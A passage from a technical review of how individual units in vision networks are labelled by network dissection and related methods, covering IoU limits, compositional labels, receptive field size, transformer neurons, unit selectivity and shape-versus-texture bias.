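| Dotted, counting all images | 10,000 | 50 | 20 | 4 | 0.061 |

The unit counts as a "dotted" detector, although 80% of its active area is red and only 8% lies on images labelled "dotted". Activity in the other 9,000 images lowers the score for "red" where it falls outside red areas, but does not affect the score for "dotted". If all images counted for both labels, "red" would score higher.

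Counting all images would instead penalise the unit for finding dots that nobody labelled. Broden's labels don't allow a fully fair comparison of the two types.

The different sets of images also change the limit on IoU. A texture label covers the full image, so if each image had one of the 47 textures, the average texture would cover 2.1% of the area used to calculate IoU. A unit active on 0.5% of that area could reach an IoU of 0.235, about four times the limit for an average colour. For the 468 scenes, the same calculation gives about 0.43. These figures are rough, because a unit may be much more or less active in the texture images than elsewhere.

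Dissection will therefore tend to report the texture when a unit responds to both a colour and a texture. The green conv1 unit labelled "veined" may be an example. This bias could also explain texture's narrow lead over colour in conv2, if the types there come from the automatic labels. The fall in colour's share from conv1 to conv2 is harder to explain this way, because the same scales apply in both layers.

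### Labels that combine several concepts

Some of these problems come from giving each unit only one concept. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, instead allowed logical combinations such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". There are too many combinations to try them all, so their program starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each with another concept using AND, OR or NOT, keeps the ten best results and repeats.

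They tested this on the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for combinations of up to ten. For one unit, the single label "bullring" had an IoU of 0.05. A longer label that included pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields reached 0.17, so the unit evidently detects sports grounds in general.

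An increase in IoU was guaranteed to some extent. The search over longer labels still includes every single-concept label, so if the search is complete, the best score cannot fall. The operators also let the search fit a label's size to the active area. OR makes a small concept larger and AND makes a large one smaller, which particularly helps colours get around the limit on their IoU.

Measurements by La Rosa and colleagues suggest that the improvement is partly of this kind. In their ResNet-18, combinations of up to three concepts raised the mean IoU from 0.05 to 0.08, but they covered only 15% of the units' active area, compared with 14% for single concepts.

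Mu and Andreas also examined 128 of their units by hand. They judged that 88 had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 40 responded to at least some unrelated ones. Fifty of the 88 had labels whose words were related in meaning, and ten detected a narrower version of a Broden concept, such as water that isn't blue. The other 28 responded to something visually consistent that their labels did not describe. For example, the unit labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no annotation.

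This casts doubt on the count of late object detectors. With a single label, the rails unit could only have been named after something that has rails, which would make it look much more high-level than it is. Those 28 units are 22% of the sample. They may not all be simple patterns, but they show that a word missing from the concept list can inflate the count of high-level types in a network's last layer too.

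The number of unique detectors also depends on the vocabulary. Only 42% of the concepts found in this layer belonged to just one unit when each label was a single concept, compared with 97% when labels could combine up to three. Units that look like duplicates under the original method often differ in ways that a longer label can describe.

The search for the best combination of concepts is another source of error. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed an algorithm guaranteed to find the combination with the highest IoU among labels built up one concept at a time. In samples of 50 units per network, the usual search had missed the best label, or connected its concepts differently, for 9% of units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. The scores changed little. In AlexNet, the mean IoU for the affected units rose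 from 0.046 to 0.049. For one unit, regrouping the same three concepts from "(table OR sink) AND white" to "(white AND table) OR sink" raised the IoU from 0.036 to 0.040. Such a small difference can decide whether a unit near the cut-off counts as a detector.

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) avoids choosing an active fraction by describing each unit with a weighted sum of concepts, which can predict how strongly the unit responds. A weighted sum works with the original graded activations, whereas logical formulas require turning them into a yes or no.

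None of this shows how labels change with depth. Mu and Andreas studied only the last layer before the classifier and listed the other layers as an open question. Later work on logical labels has also concentrated on final layers. Counting concept types would also need a new rule, because a label such as "water AND NOT blue" combines an object with a colour. Such a label does show that colour can still matter for a late unit whose single-concept label would be an object.

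### Moving the cut-off

Zhou and colleagues say that changing the cut-off of 0.04 changes the number of detectors in every network but that "relative orderings remain stable". This is a good defence of their comparison between networks, but the same stability cannot hold in general for concept types within a layer. It also does not address the active fraction, which their own sweep shows to be important.

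Because of the limit on IoU, raising the cut-off to 0.06 at an active fraction of 0.5% would exclude any colour of average coverage from every layer, however well a unit matched it, though small objects could still pass. Lowering the cut-off to 0.02 would admit colours that cover up to 25% of the pixels. A strict cut-off would affect conv1 most, since most of its interpretable units detect colours. The total number of detectors would therefore probably appear to grow more steeply with depth under a strict cut-off and less steeply under a loose one.

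The rise in the share of object units is much harder to attribute to the settings, because both the crowd workers and Dreyer and colleagues found it without using IoU.

"Simple patterns" describes the early layers better than "colour and texture", because it also covers the edges, lines and contrasts that Broden leaves out. It is uncertain which of these appears first, because colours and textures do not have an equal chance of being assigned to a unit, and the others cannot be assigned because Broden has no labels for them.

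The finding that conv5 has few colour units applies only to strong responses. Zhou and colleagues varied the fraction of pixels on which each unit counts as active, but only in conv5. Doing the same in all five layers would show whether objects still overtake colours and textures around conv3 when that fraction is 4%.

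## Receptive field size as an explanation

The measurement settings are unlikely to explain the rise in object units with depth, so the cause must lie mainly in the networks. The simplest explanation would be that early units receive too little of the image to match an object. A conv1 filter in AlexNet covers 11×11 pixels, while the theoretical receptive field of a conv5 unit is 163 pixels wide. If receptive field size alone determined the concept type, stacking convolutional layers would produce the progression regardless of what the network had learned.

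### How much of the window units use

In their 2014 study, Zhou and colleagues also measured how much of the theoretical window affects a unit in practice. From about 200,000 images, they took those that activated the unit most. They made about 5,000 copies of each image and covered a different spot in each copy with a random patch of 11×11 pixels, moving the patch three pixels at a time. For each image, they mapped the spots that were important to the unit, meaning those where the patch changed its activation a lot. They centred each map on the position where the unit had been most active and averaged the maps. The important region in the average is the unit's *empirical receptive field*.

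The table gives the average widths in pixels for the two AlexNets. The last two columns give the area of each window in the Places network as a share of a 227×227 image.

| Layer | Theoretical width | Measured, Places | Measured, ImageNet | Theoretical area | Measured area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 9% | 3% |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 | 19% | 5% |
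| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 33% | 7% |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 | 74% | 10% |

From pool1 to pool5, the theoretical width of the receptive field grows tenfold, but the measured width grows only fourfold. If a standing person fills the height of the picture, the head is about 30 pixels high, which fits the measured receptive field in pool2 but not in pool1. A car that spans a quarter of the picture is 57 pixels long and just fits the measured receptive field in conv4. A bed that spans half of the picture is too wide for the measured receptive field of any layer, even pool5.

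Late units for large things such as buildings must therefore often respond to only part of the object. Network dissection can still match such a unit to the whole object, because a unit that is active at many positions on a building can cover the building's mask. Classifiers restricted to small patches can also recognise many objects, so the receptive field only has to contain enough evidence of the object, which may be much less than the whole object.

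Luo and colleagues explain why the centre of a window matters most. With two layers of 3×3 filters, the centre pixel of the 5×5 window can influence the unit along nine paths, but a corner pixel has only one. As layers are added, the influence approaches a bell curve around the centre. For n layers of filters k pixels wide, with equal weights and a stride of one, its standard deviation is

√(n(k² − 1) / 12)

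With 20 layers of 3×3 filters, the theoretical receptive field is 41 pixels wide, but the region within two standard deviations of the centre is only about 15 pixels wide. With 80 layers, the widths are 161 and about 29 pixels. Quadrupling the number of layers makes the theoretical field about four times as wide but only about doubles the width of the region with most of the influence.

Training also changes this region. Luo and colleagues found that training a ResNet to label street scenes increased the effective width from about 100 pixels to almost 150, within a theoretical window of 505 pixels. In AlexNet's pool5, measured widths vary by about 20 pixels from the average, although every unit has the same theoretical window. A unit that learns to detect lamps may have a small measured window because it responds to nothing else. Measured size therefore depends partly on what a unit detects,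 and only the theoretical window sets a firm limit.

### Window size, nonlinear steps and training

Each AlexNet layer has a larger receptive field than the one before, but it also comes after more nonlinear steps, which can combine evidence in ways a single filter cannot. Training determines which of these combinations the network uses. Comparing early and late layers of AlexNet cannot separate the effect of receptive field size from that of the nonlinear steps, but other comparisons can hold some of these causes constant.

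| Comparison | Theoretical window | Nonlinear steps | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early and late layers of AlexNet | Different | Different | Same |
| One layer before and after training | Same | Same | Different |
| Early and late layers of a vision transformer | Whole image in both | Different | Same |

AlexNet's unit counts show that a large enough receptive field is not sufficient to produce interpretable part units. An object that covers 0.5% of a 227-pixel image is only about 16 pixels wide and tall. Heads and wheels of that size fit easily within conv2's theoretical receptive field, which is 51 pixels wide. Yet conv2 of the Places network has no interpretable part units.

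A unit with a large receptive field can still detect something simple. A conv5 unit could respond to plain red anywhere in its receptive field, but few conv5 units detect colours. Receptive field size can therefore help explain why objects are rare in early layers, but not why colours become rare in late ones.

The measured receptive fields of the Places and ImageNet networks differ by less than two pixels in every layer, yet the networks' late layers have different mixes of concept types. Such a small difference in size is unlikely to cause this, so the training task probably does.

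### The same windows without training

The original dissection study included an AlexNet with random weights, but Bau and colleagues compared it with the other networks only at conv5 and gave no counts for it in the text. It therefore provides little evidence about the order in which concept types appear across layers. The study's training snapshots of conv5 are more useful because they show that object and part detectors appeared only during training, although the theoretical receptive field was 163 pixels wide from the start. One unit that Zhou and colleagues followed through training was among the first to settle on a concept, and it detected snowy mountains by step 2,446.

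Other methods also find mostly low-level concepts in untrained networks, such as the default colour labels that La Rosa and colleagues reported. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) found that low-level properties such as colour easily predicted an untrained network's responses, while high-level information such as image labels was a better predictor after training.

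Untrained late layers nevertheless contain a lot of information about shape, even if no single unit matches a particular shape. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images of shapes with various textures and colours, then trained a linear classifier to identify each property from the upper layers of untrained networks. The classifier identified colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, and identified shape more accurately than texture. With large letters made of small ones, it identified both the large and the small letters with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

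Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks to classify one of the properties. After training, the classifier could read that property more accurately, unless its accuracy was already perfect, and the other properties less accurately, though still better than chance. This might help explain why colour detectors decline in late layers of networks that classify objects or scenes, since colour alone is rarely enough to identify either. The experiment used artificial images and measured whole layers, so it is only indirect evidence about the labels of single units.

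A few units in untrained networks respond selectively to objects. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) tested AlexNets with random weights on grey images of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. Each position in an activation map counted as a separate unit, so conv5 had 43,264 units instead of 256. The share of units that responded significantly more to faces than to the other images was 0.008% in conv1, 0.05% in conv2, 0.49% in conv3, 0.53% in conv4 and 0.58% in conv5.

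The share rises about tenfold between conv2 and conv3, which is also where the object share rises most in the trained Places network. The network's design alone can therefore make object selectivity slightly more common with depth. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Cheon, Baek and Paik, 2022) reports that both the number of selective units and the sharpness of their selectivity increased with depth for nine kinds of furniture and household objects. Conv5 had an average of 565 units selective for toilets, 339 for sofas and 294 for monitors, but only about 32 for each of the other six kinds.

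These results fall far short of the progression in trained networks. Fewer than 1% of conv5 positions preferred faces, and Baek and colleagues found selective units for only 39 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Classes of objects with simple, distinctive shapes tended to have more selective units. The test is also easier to pass than dissection. A unit only has to respond more to faces than to a few other categories, so it could pass and still respond to so many other things that its IoU for faces would be tiny. Because AlexNet's window and its number of nonlinear steps grow together, neither study shows which one causes the increase with depth.

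Training on ImageNet photographs with recognisable faces removed made the face units less selective. When Baek and colleagues instead added face images to ImageNet, the trained network had fewer face units than the untrained one, but those units were more selective. Training can evidently strengthen or weaken a preference produced by the random weights.

The gap between self-supervised and supervised networks in conv5 is another effect of training. According to the titles of MIT CSAIL's results pages, 48 of 256 units cover 21 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04 in an AlexNet trained to predict sound, while 99 of 256 units cover 61 concepts at the same threshold in one trained on Places.

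*Shape or Texture* (2021) estimated how many dimensions of the activations in the last two stages of a ResNet50 encoded shape, and how many encoded texture, as the network trained on ImageNet. At first the activations were very sensitive to texture, but the texture share fell and the shape share rose as training went on. Zhou and colleagues saw no such order in the labels of AlexNet's conv5 units, so the shift may be visible only in the layer as a whole, or only in some networks. The theoretical receptive field stayed the same size throughout training in both networks.

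### Transformers that can use the whole image

A *vision transformer* has no growing window. It cuts the image into patches and represents each patch by a vector, which passes through a series of blocks. In each block, an *attention* step lets every patch take in information from every other patch, and a small network then processes each vector separately. This network's output channels, called neurons, play the role of units. Even a neuron in the first block can draw on the whole image. If small windows were the only reason for simple early concepts, object neurons could therefore appear from the start.

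In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues tested this on four transformers with the same design, each with 12 blocks of 768 neurons, but different training:

- a standard vision transformer, trained on labelled images from a larger version of ImageNet
- DINOv2, trained on 142 million images without labels
- MAE, trained to fill in hidden parts of images
- the image half of CLIP, trained to match images with captions

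For comparison, they included a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. They labelled the neurons in all five networks with CLIP-Dissect. CLIP scored how well each of 20,000 common English words fit each of 113,305 images from ImageNet and Broden, and each neuron got the word whose scores best matched the images that activated it most.

Dorszewski and colleagues kept only the neurons whose match was better than the average for their layer. That left about 310 to 330 neurons per transformer layer, and 32, 92, 209, 423 and 893 in the five ResNet50 layers they examined. They sorted the words into categories and counted the neurons in each.

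All four transformers had mostly colour neurons in the first layer and almost none in the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, while objects, animals and plants became dominant later. The ResNet50 followed the same general order but had more texture neurons in its middle layers than the transformers did on average. These results are some of the best evidence that colours come before textures and textures before objects, because they cover every transformer block and include categories for all three, though not a separate one for parts.

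Concepts also repeated more often in early layers. Nineteen neurons in the first layer of the standard transformer were labelled "green", while concepts in late layers usually appeared only once or twice. The number of different concepts roughly doubled from fewer than 100 in early layers, although the number of labelled neurons hardly changed.

The training task made a difference here too. Almost half of the labelled neurons in MAE's middle layers had texture or material labels, and about a quarter of those in CLIP's late layers had labels for activities such as golf or cooking, which captions often mention. When Dorszewski and colleagues trained three of the transformers further to classify blood cells, colour and texture labels became more common and object labels less common. All of these networks could use the whole image in every layer.

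### Limits of the transformer evidence

The study sets each layer's threshold at that layer's average, which keeps a similar share of neurons in every layer, even if most labels in one layer are poor. The study therefore cannot show whether early neurons are harder to label than late ones, as they are in AlexNet. According to Dorszewski and colleagues, a fixed threshold would give DINOv2 more concepts but would not change the results for the categories.

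The categories are partly subjective. Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT sorted the 1,450 words used as labels, and the researchers checked and adjusted the result. Each word had to go into exactly one category, even if it fitted several. Mistakes could change the exact shares, but moving a few borderline words would hardly reverse a shift from mostly "green" and "orange" to mostly animals and objects.

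To check the labels without relying on words, Dorszewski and colleagues used a program trained on human ratings to score the complexity of the five images that activated each neuron most. Complexity rose steadily with depth in three of the transformers. In DINOv2, it peaked in the middle layers, dipped and then rose again. Complex images do not always show objects, but the trend agrees with the labels.

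A more serious limit is that a transformer able to attend to the whole image may still attend only to nearby parts of it. Each attention step has several parallel parts, called heads, which can attend at different distances. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) measured each head's average attention distance over 5,000 images. In transformers trained on a very large collection, the lowest layers had both local and global heads, and the highest layers had only global ones. Large transformers trained only on ImageNet did not learn to attend locally in their early layers, and they performed much worse.

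The plain attention layers in *ConViT* (2021) became more local during training. The lower layers stayed that way, while the upper ones later became somewhat less local. A neuron in an early transformer layer may therefore detect colours partly because its network has learned to attend to small areas of the image. Dorszewski and colleagues did not measure attention distances, so their results cannot rule this out.

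Whether this happens depends on training details. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, trained small transformers on 50,000 to 100,000 images. They measured attention distance as a fraction of the longest distance in the image, so a head that attends equally to every patch would score about 0.42. On one image set, the most local head scored 0.316 after simple training and 0.008 after training with three additional techniques. Of the three, CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, was responsible for the change. They did not label any neurons, but labelling those in both versions would directly test the window explanation. If colours also came first in the version with long-range early attention, the order would not require small windows.

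Some early transformer heads do use distant information. Raghu and colleagues found that lower transformer layers had larger effective receptive fields than lower ResNet layers. They also found that first-block heads with longer attention distances had features less like those of early ResNet layers. A ResNet unit labelled "green" might therefore respond to a green patch, while a transformer neuron with the same label responds to the overall colour of a photograph. CLIP-Dissect cannot tell these apart, because it scores whole images and not regions.

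*VisualScratchpad* (2026) found a similar order using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few learned features. Across six layers of a larger CLIP transformer, colours and simple textures appeared early, objects in the middle and scenes late. The order therefore isn't limited to single neurons, but the study describes the features from examples and doesn't report counts by type.

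### What the window leaves to nonlinear steps

The available window is the same in every transformer block, so the most obvious remaining difference between early and late blocks is the number of nonlinear steps. Dorszewski and colleagues also suggest that complex concepts may need these steps. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011), the best neuron in a deep network trained without labels detected faces with 81.7% accuracy. The best neuron in a one-layer network reached 71%, and the best of 100,000 linear filters reached 74%, while always answering "no face" gave 64.8%. Several steps helped, although the one-layer network may not have had the same window size as the deep one.

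Window size convincingly explains why most object detectors are absent from AlexNet's conv1, where an 11-pixel window rarely contains enough evidence of an object. It is a less convincing explanation in conv2, whose window can hold many small objects. In later layers, the larger window makes object detectors possible, but it doesn't explain why a network forms them or why colour detectors disappear. Untrained networks with a large window and several nonlinear steps have only a weak preference for objects, so most of the late object detectors depend on training. How much the nonlinear steps contribute is less clear, because nobody has yet shown that the early transformer neurons with colour labels use the whole image.

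## What a unit's single label leaves out

The labels alone do not establish that a late unit labelled "dog" responds to dogs as such. They also do not establish that colour and texture have disappeared from the late layers, even though few units there carry those labels.

The label "dog" records only the unit's best match on the concept list. The unit may not be selective for dogs, which would require it to respond strongly to most dogs and weakly to most other things. Even a selective unit might respond to fur, or to something else that usually appears with dogs, rather than to their shape.

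### How selective object detectors are

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several measures of selectivity on the same units. They used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and recorded how its last three hidden layers responded to the 721,536 images that it classified correctly. These layers are conv5 and two fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7. The main measures were:

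- *precision*: the share of a unit's 60 most activating images that belong to a single class
- *class selectivity*: (a − b) / (a + b), where a is the unit's mean activation for one class and b its mean for all other images
- *recall at perfect precision*: the share of a class's images that activate the unit more than any image of another class does
- *informedness*: the share of the class's images above a threshold, minus the share of all other images above it, at the threshold that makes this difference largest

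These measures can differ widely for the same unit. Of the 60 images that most activate one unit in fc6, 59 show Monarch butterflies, a precision of 0.98. But those 59 are only about 5% of the 1,241 Monarch images, and 72 other Monarch images did not activate the unit at all. Gale and colleagues report that at the threshold with the highest informedness, 0.82, over 99% of the images above the threshold show something other than a Monarch.

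That last figure partly reflects the rarity of Monarchs, which make up only 0.17% of the images. Even a threshold that admitted every Monarch and just 10% of everything else would admit 1,241 Monarchs and about 72,000 other images, so 98% of the total would be false alarms. An informedness of 0.82 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 91%, which is the average of the rates of correct answers for images with and without the object. This is higher than the 85.6% that Bau, Zhu and colleagues reported for their aeroplane unit in VGG-16. The two studies describe units of similar quality, which do much better than guessing even though most of the images that activate them do not show the object.

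The low recall figures are harder to dismiss, because the rarity of a class does not limit recall in the same way. The highest recall at perfect precision in any of the three layers was 8%, for another Monarch unit, so no unit responded to every image of one class more strongly than to all other images.

Conv5, the layer that dissection covers, did worse than the fully connected layers. In its most precise unit, 77 of the 100 most activating images came from one class. The comparison somewhat understates conv5's selectivity because ImageNet's classes are narrow. A unit that responded perfectly to dogs in general would spread its top images over more than 100 breeds, so its precision for each breed would be low.

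A second test avoids this problem. Gale and colleagues tested units that Zhou and colleagues had labelled "bus" on 100,000 ImageNet images, 300 of them from the three bus classes. The table gives the results for the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places365.

| IoU for "bus" | Buses among the 100 most activating images |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 53 |
| 0.15 | 45 |
| 0.08 | 24 |
| 0.07 | 19 |
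| 0.06 | 12 |
| 0.04 | 12 |
| 0.04 | 8 |

A random set of 100 images would contain 0.3 buses on average, so even the weakest unit is far above chance. But buses make up most of the top images for only one of the seven units, and about one in ten for the units near the cut-off. Some of the apparent errors may be photographs that contain a bus but are labeled as something else, since ImageNet gives each image a single class.

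In GoogLeNet, IoU was a poorer guide. The bus unit with the highest IoU in the ImageNet-trained network, 0.11, had no buses among its top 100 images, while another bus unit with an IoU of 0.08 had 58. The first unit may respond to a feature that buses share with many other things in ImageNet but with few in Broden.

People also found few objects in images generated to activate AlexNet's units. At least five people judged whether each unit's panel of 100 images showed a common object, animal or place. At least 80% of them said yes for 4.3% of conv5 units and 59.3% of output units. But in the AlexNet trained on Places205, 114 of 256 conv5 units counted as interpretable object units. The networks had different training, and generated images are harder to interpret than photographs, so the gap reflects the two tests more than the units. For one conv5 unit, people wrote "dogs" and the photograph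 that activated it most showed a retriever, but the class selectivity index gave "monitor".

Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers, though they accept that this depends on how the term is defined. They suggest that a detector might have to respond to most images of its category and have more hits than false alarms. Dissection uses the word in a much weaker sense, so their results do not change its counts, but they do rule out reading those counts as the number of units that could reliably indicate whether an object is present.

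### How a fur unit gets the label "dog"

Gale and colleagues suggest that their butterfly unit responds to some unknown feature more common in Monarchs than elsewhere. For a dog unit, fur is an obvious candidate for such a feature.

Suppose a unit responds to shaggy fur wherever it occurs. Dogs cover 1% of the pixels in the collection, and the unit is active on 0.5%. Because dogs are the most common furry things in these photographs, 60% of the unit's active area lies on dogs and the rest on cats, sheep and rugs. The overlap is 0.3% of the pixels and the union is 1.2%, so the IoU for "dog" is 0.25, a very high score for dissection. Unless the list contains a better-fitting concept, such as fur itself, dissection labels the unit a dog detector.

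A unit that recognised dogs by their outline could get exactly the same score as one that responded to fur. Dogs and fur nearly always appear together in ordinary photographs, so no measure of overlap on those photographs can distinguish the two units. Telling them apart requires images that show one feature without the other, such as a dog-shaped object without fur.

Real units can behave similarly. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) describes a conv5 unit in AlexNet that seems to respond to the torsos of grazing animals. The unit outlines parts of sheep, cows and horses, but a single label can name only one of the three.

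### Images that set shape against texture

The best-known attempt to separate shape from texture tested whole networks rather than units. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) used *style transfer*, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. The researchers combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 texture images, such as patches of skin or fur, to make 1,280 *cue-conflict* images. One has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People and networks sorted the images into 16 categories, and the researchers counted the answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

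| | Answers by shape | Answers by texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

A ResNet-50 classified an image of a cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant. This preference for texture over shape does not come from the network's design. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class, it classified images by shape in 81% of cases.

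A network can classify ordinary photographs with high accuracy from small patches alone. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a variant of ResNet-50 called BagNet by replacing many of its 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, which keeps the receptive field small. BagNet scores each patch for every class and averages the scores, so it ignores where the patches are in the image. With patches of 17×17 pixels, the correct class was among its five best guesses for 80.5% of images, about as often as for AlexNet. With patches of 33×33 pixels, this rose to 87.6%.

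Ordinary networks resemble BagNets to some extent. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs, keeping local patterns but destroying the overall layout, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. The effect on VGG-16 of covering two places more than 30 pixels apart was also nearly the sum of the effects of covering each alone. Deeper networks combined distant parts of the image more.

A small patch can contain more than texture, however. The patches that BagNets relied on included flamingos' beaks and animals' eyes and legs. For the tench, a fish that anglers like to hold up for photos, the best evidence was often fingers against a greenish background. These experiments show that networks can do without an object's whole outline, but a patch can still contain a smaller shape, such as a beak.

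### Newer tests of texture bias

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the cue-conflict test on several grounds. The texture in these images often includes pieces of outline and colour. It fills the background as well as the object, which gives the texture class more area. Participants answered by clicking on silhouettes of the categories, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

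Burgert and colleagues also argue that the cue a network follows when cues conflict need not be the one it depends on in ordinary photographs. They therefore removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt overall shape, and used a 6×6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the image to grey. The table shows accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original images.

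| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Smoothing | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |

The basic ResNet-50's performance drops most by far under the finer shuffle, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. This is consistent with the BagNet results. The tiles of the 6×6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so nearly every 33-pixel patch in a shuffled image crosses a boundary between tiles, and a BagNet's performance would drop too.

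In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out a more basic problem: many cue-conflict images are hard to recognise. When 88 people named the textures in a sample of these images, their agreement was only 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For shapes it was 0.73. The percentages for shape and texture also leave out answers that match neither. When networks can choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they name the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%, so the published preferences describe a minority of their answers.

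Kim and colleagues made a new test with clearer images from ten classes with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. They scored each network by how high it ranked the correct class among all classes. Texture made up 0.49 of a ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 0.77 on the old images. This shows that the network can use either cue about equally well when the cue is clear, but not which one matters more for a dog, which has both.

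The suppression results have met with an objection of their own. Shuffling may hurt more than smoothing simply because it destroys more of what distinguishes the categories. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to equalise the damage. They described every image by a fixed set of simple measurements that involve no trained network, and calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage that a manipulation does is then

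damage = 1 − J (altered images) / J (original images)

Jiang and colleagues found that, at similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which removes texture, than from bending the image along a grid, which distorts shape. This reverses the conclusion of Burgert and colleagues. But Jiang and colleagues also changed the manipulations, and blurring doesn't remove only texture. In their own check, it reduced one of the two measures of shape to 57% of its original value. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also reports a texture preference in standard networks, but it again relies on images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another.

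This disagreement is partly about words. At a scale of a few pixels, a tuft of fur is both a texture and a set of short edges, and blurring removes both. The studies agree more about large shapes. A basic ResNet-50 keeps 83% of its accuracy when the image is cut into nine pieces, each about 75 pixels wide, and shuffled. That width is close to the average width of the region a late AlexNet unit responds to, which is 72 pixels.

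These experiments measure a network's final answer, so they are only indirect evidence about single units. Still, if a network needs little of an object's overall form to classify it, its accuracy is unlikely to depend on units that detect that form. A late unit labelled "dog" is more likely to respond to fur, a snout or a pair of eyes than to the overall form of a dog, and the label doesn't specify which.

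### Texture and colour after the early layers

The cue-conflict results are also evidence against the idea that texture disappears from late layers. AlexNet classified the cue-conflict images by texture more often than by shape, and its fully connected layers receive only the output of conv5. Conv5 must therefore pass on plenty of information about texture, even though few of its units have texture labels.

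A single label can leave out other concepts that a unit matches. For example, a unit labelled "lamp" that also matches yellow is not counted as a colour detector. Labels can also miss information about a concept when it is spread over many units, none of which matches the concept well on its own.

Fong and Vedaldi measured how much this spreading matters. For each Broden concept that has masks, they compared the best single unit in a layer with a weighted combination of all its units. The combination predicts a mask from the units' thresholded maps:

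M = σ(Σ wₖ · [Aₖ > Tₖ])

The bracket is 1 where unit k is active and 0 elsewhere, and wₖ is the unit's weight for this concept. The function σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and the predicted mask contains every pixel where M exceeds one half. Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights on one set of images and tested them on another. In a second task, they used the average of each unit's unthresholded map to predict whether an image contained the concept anywhere.

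For an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the table shows the percentage of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single unit.

| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline the concept | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Say whether it is present | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

The exceptions were mostly concepts with very few training images or very small objects, where the weights are hard to learn. Both methods generally did better in later layers, except for colours.

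Colours also needed unusually many units. In conv5, outlining a colour took 128 units, half of the layer, while outlining an object worked best with about 16 and outlining a material or a part with about 8. The threshold explains part of this. It leaves each unit's active region so small that covering an average colour would take at least 18 units, even if their regions did not overlap. The second task has no such threshold, and most concept types still improved until about 50 units were used. The threshold therefore exaggerates how widely a layer spreads its information, but the information is spread across many units even without it.

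The weights suggest that colour is part of how conv5 represents objects. Fong and Vedaldi treated each concept's weights as a vector, so that they could add and subtract concepts. "Grass" minus "green" plus "blue" was closest to "sky", and "grass" minus "green" was closest to "earth", "path" and "brown". The similarities are weak, at about 0.2 on a scale where identical directions score 1, but they would be hard to explain if conv5 had discarded colour.

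The self-supervised networks, which had few object detectors in conv5, gained more from combining units in the same comparison. Their results improved five- to sixfold over the best single unit, compared with two- to fourfold for networks trained with labels. Fong and Vedaldi infer that self-supervised networks spread concepts over more units. If so, counting detectors understates what self-supervised networks represent more than it does for networks trained with labels.

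Recent work suggests the same about the layer just before the classifier. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tried to divide this layer into one part for an image's content and another for its style, meaning texture, colour and artistic rendering. They used photographs repainted in many styles, so that each image had 99 others with the same scene and 99 with the same style. They then found each image's nearest neighbours in each part of the layer and compared how many shared its style.

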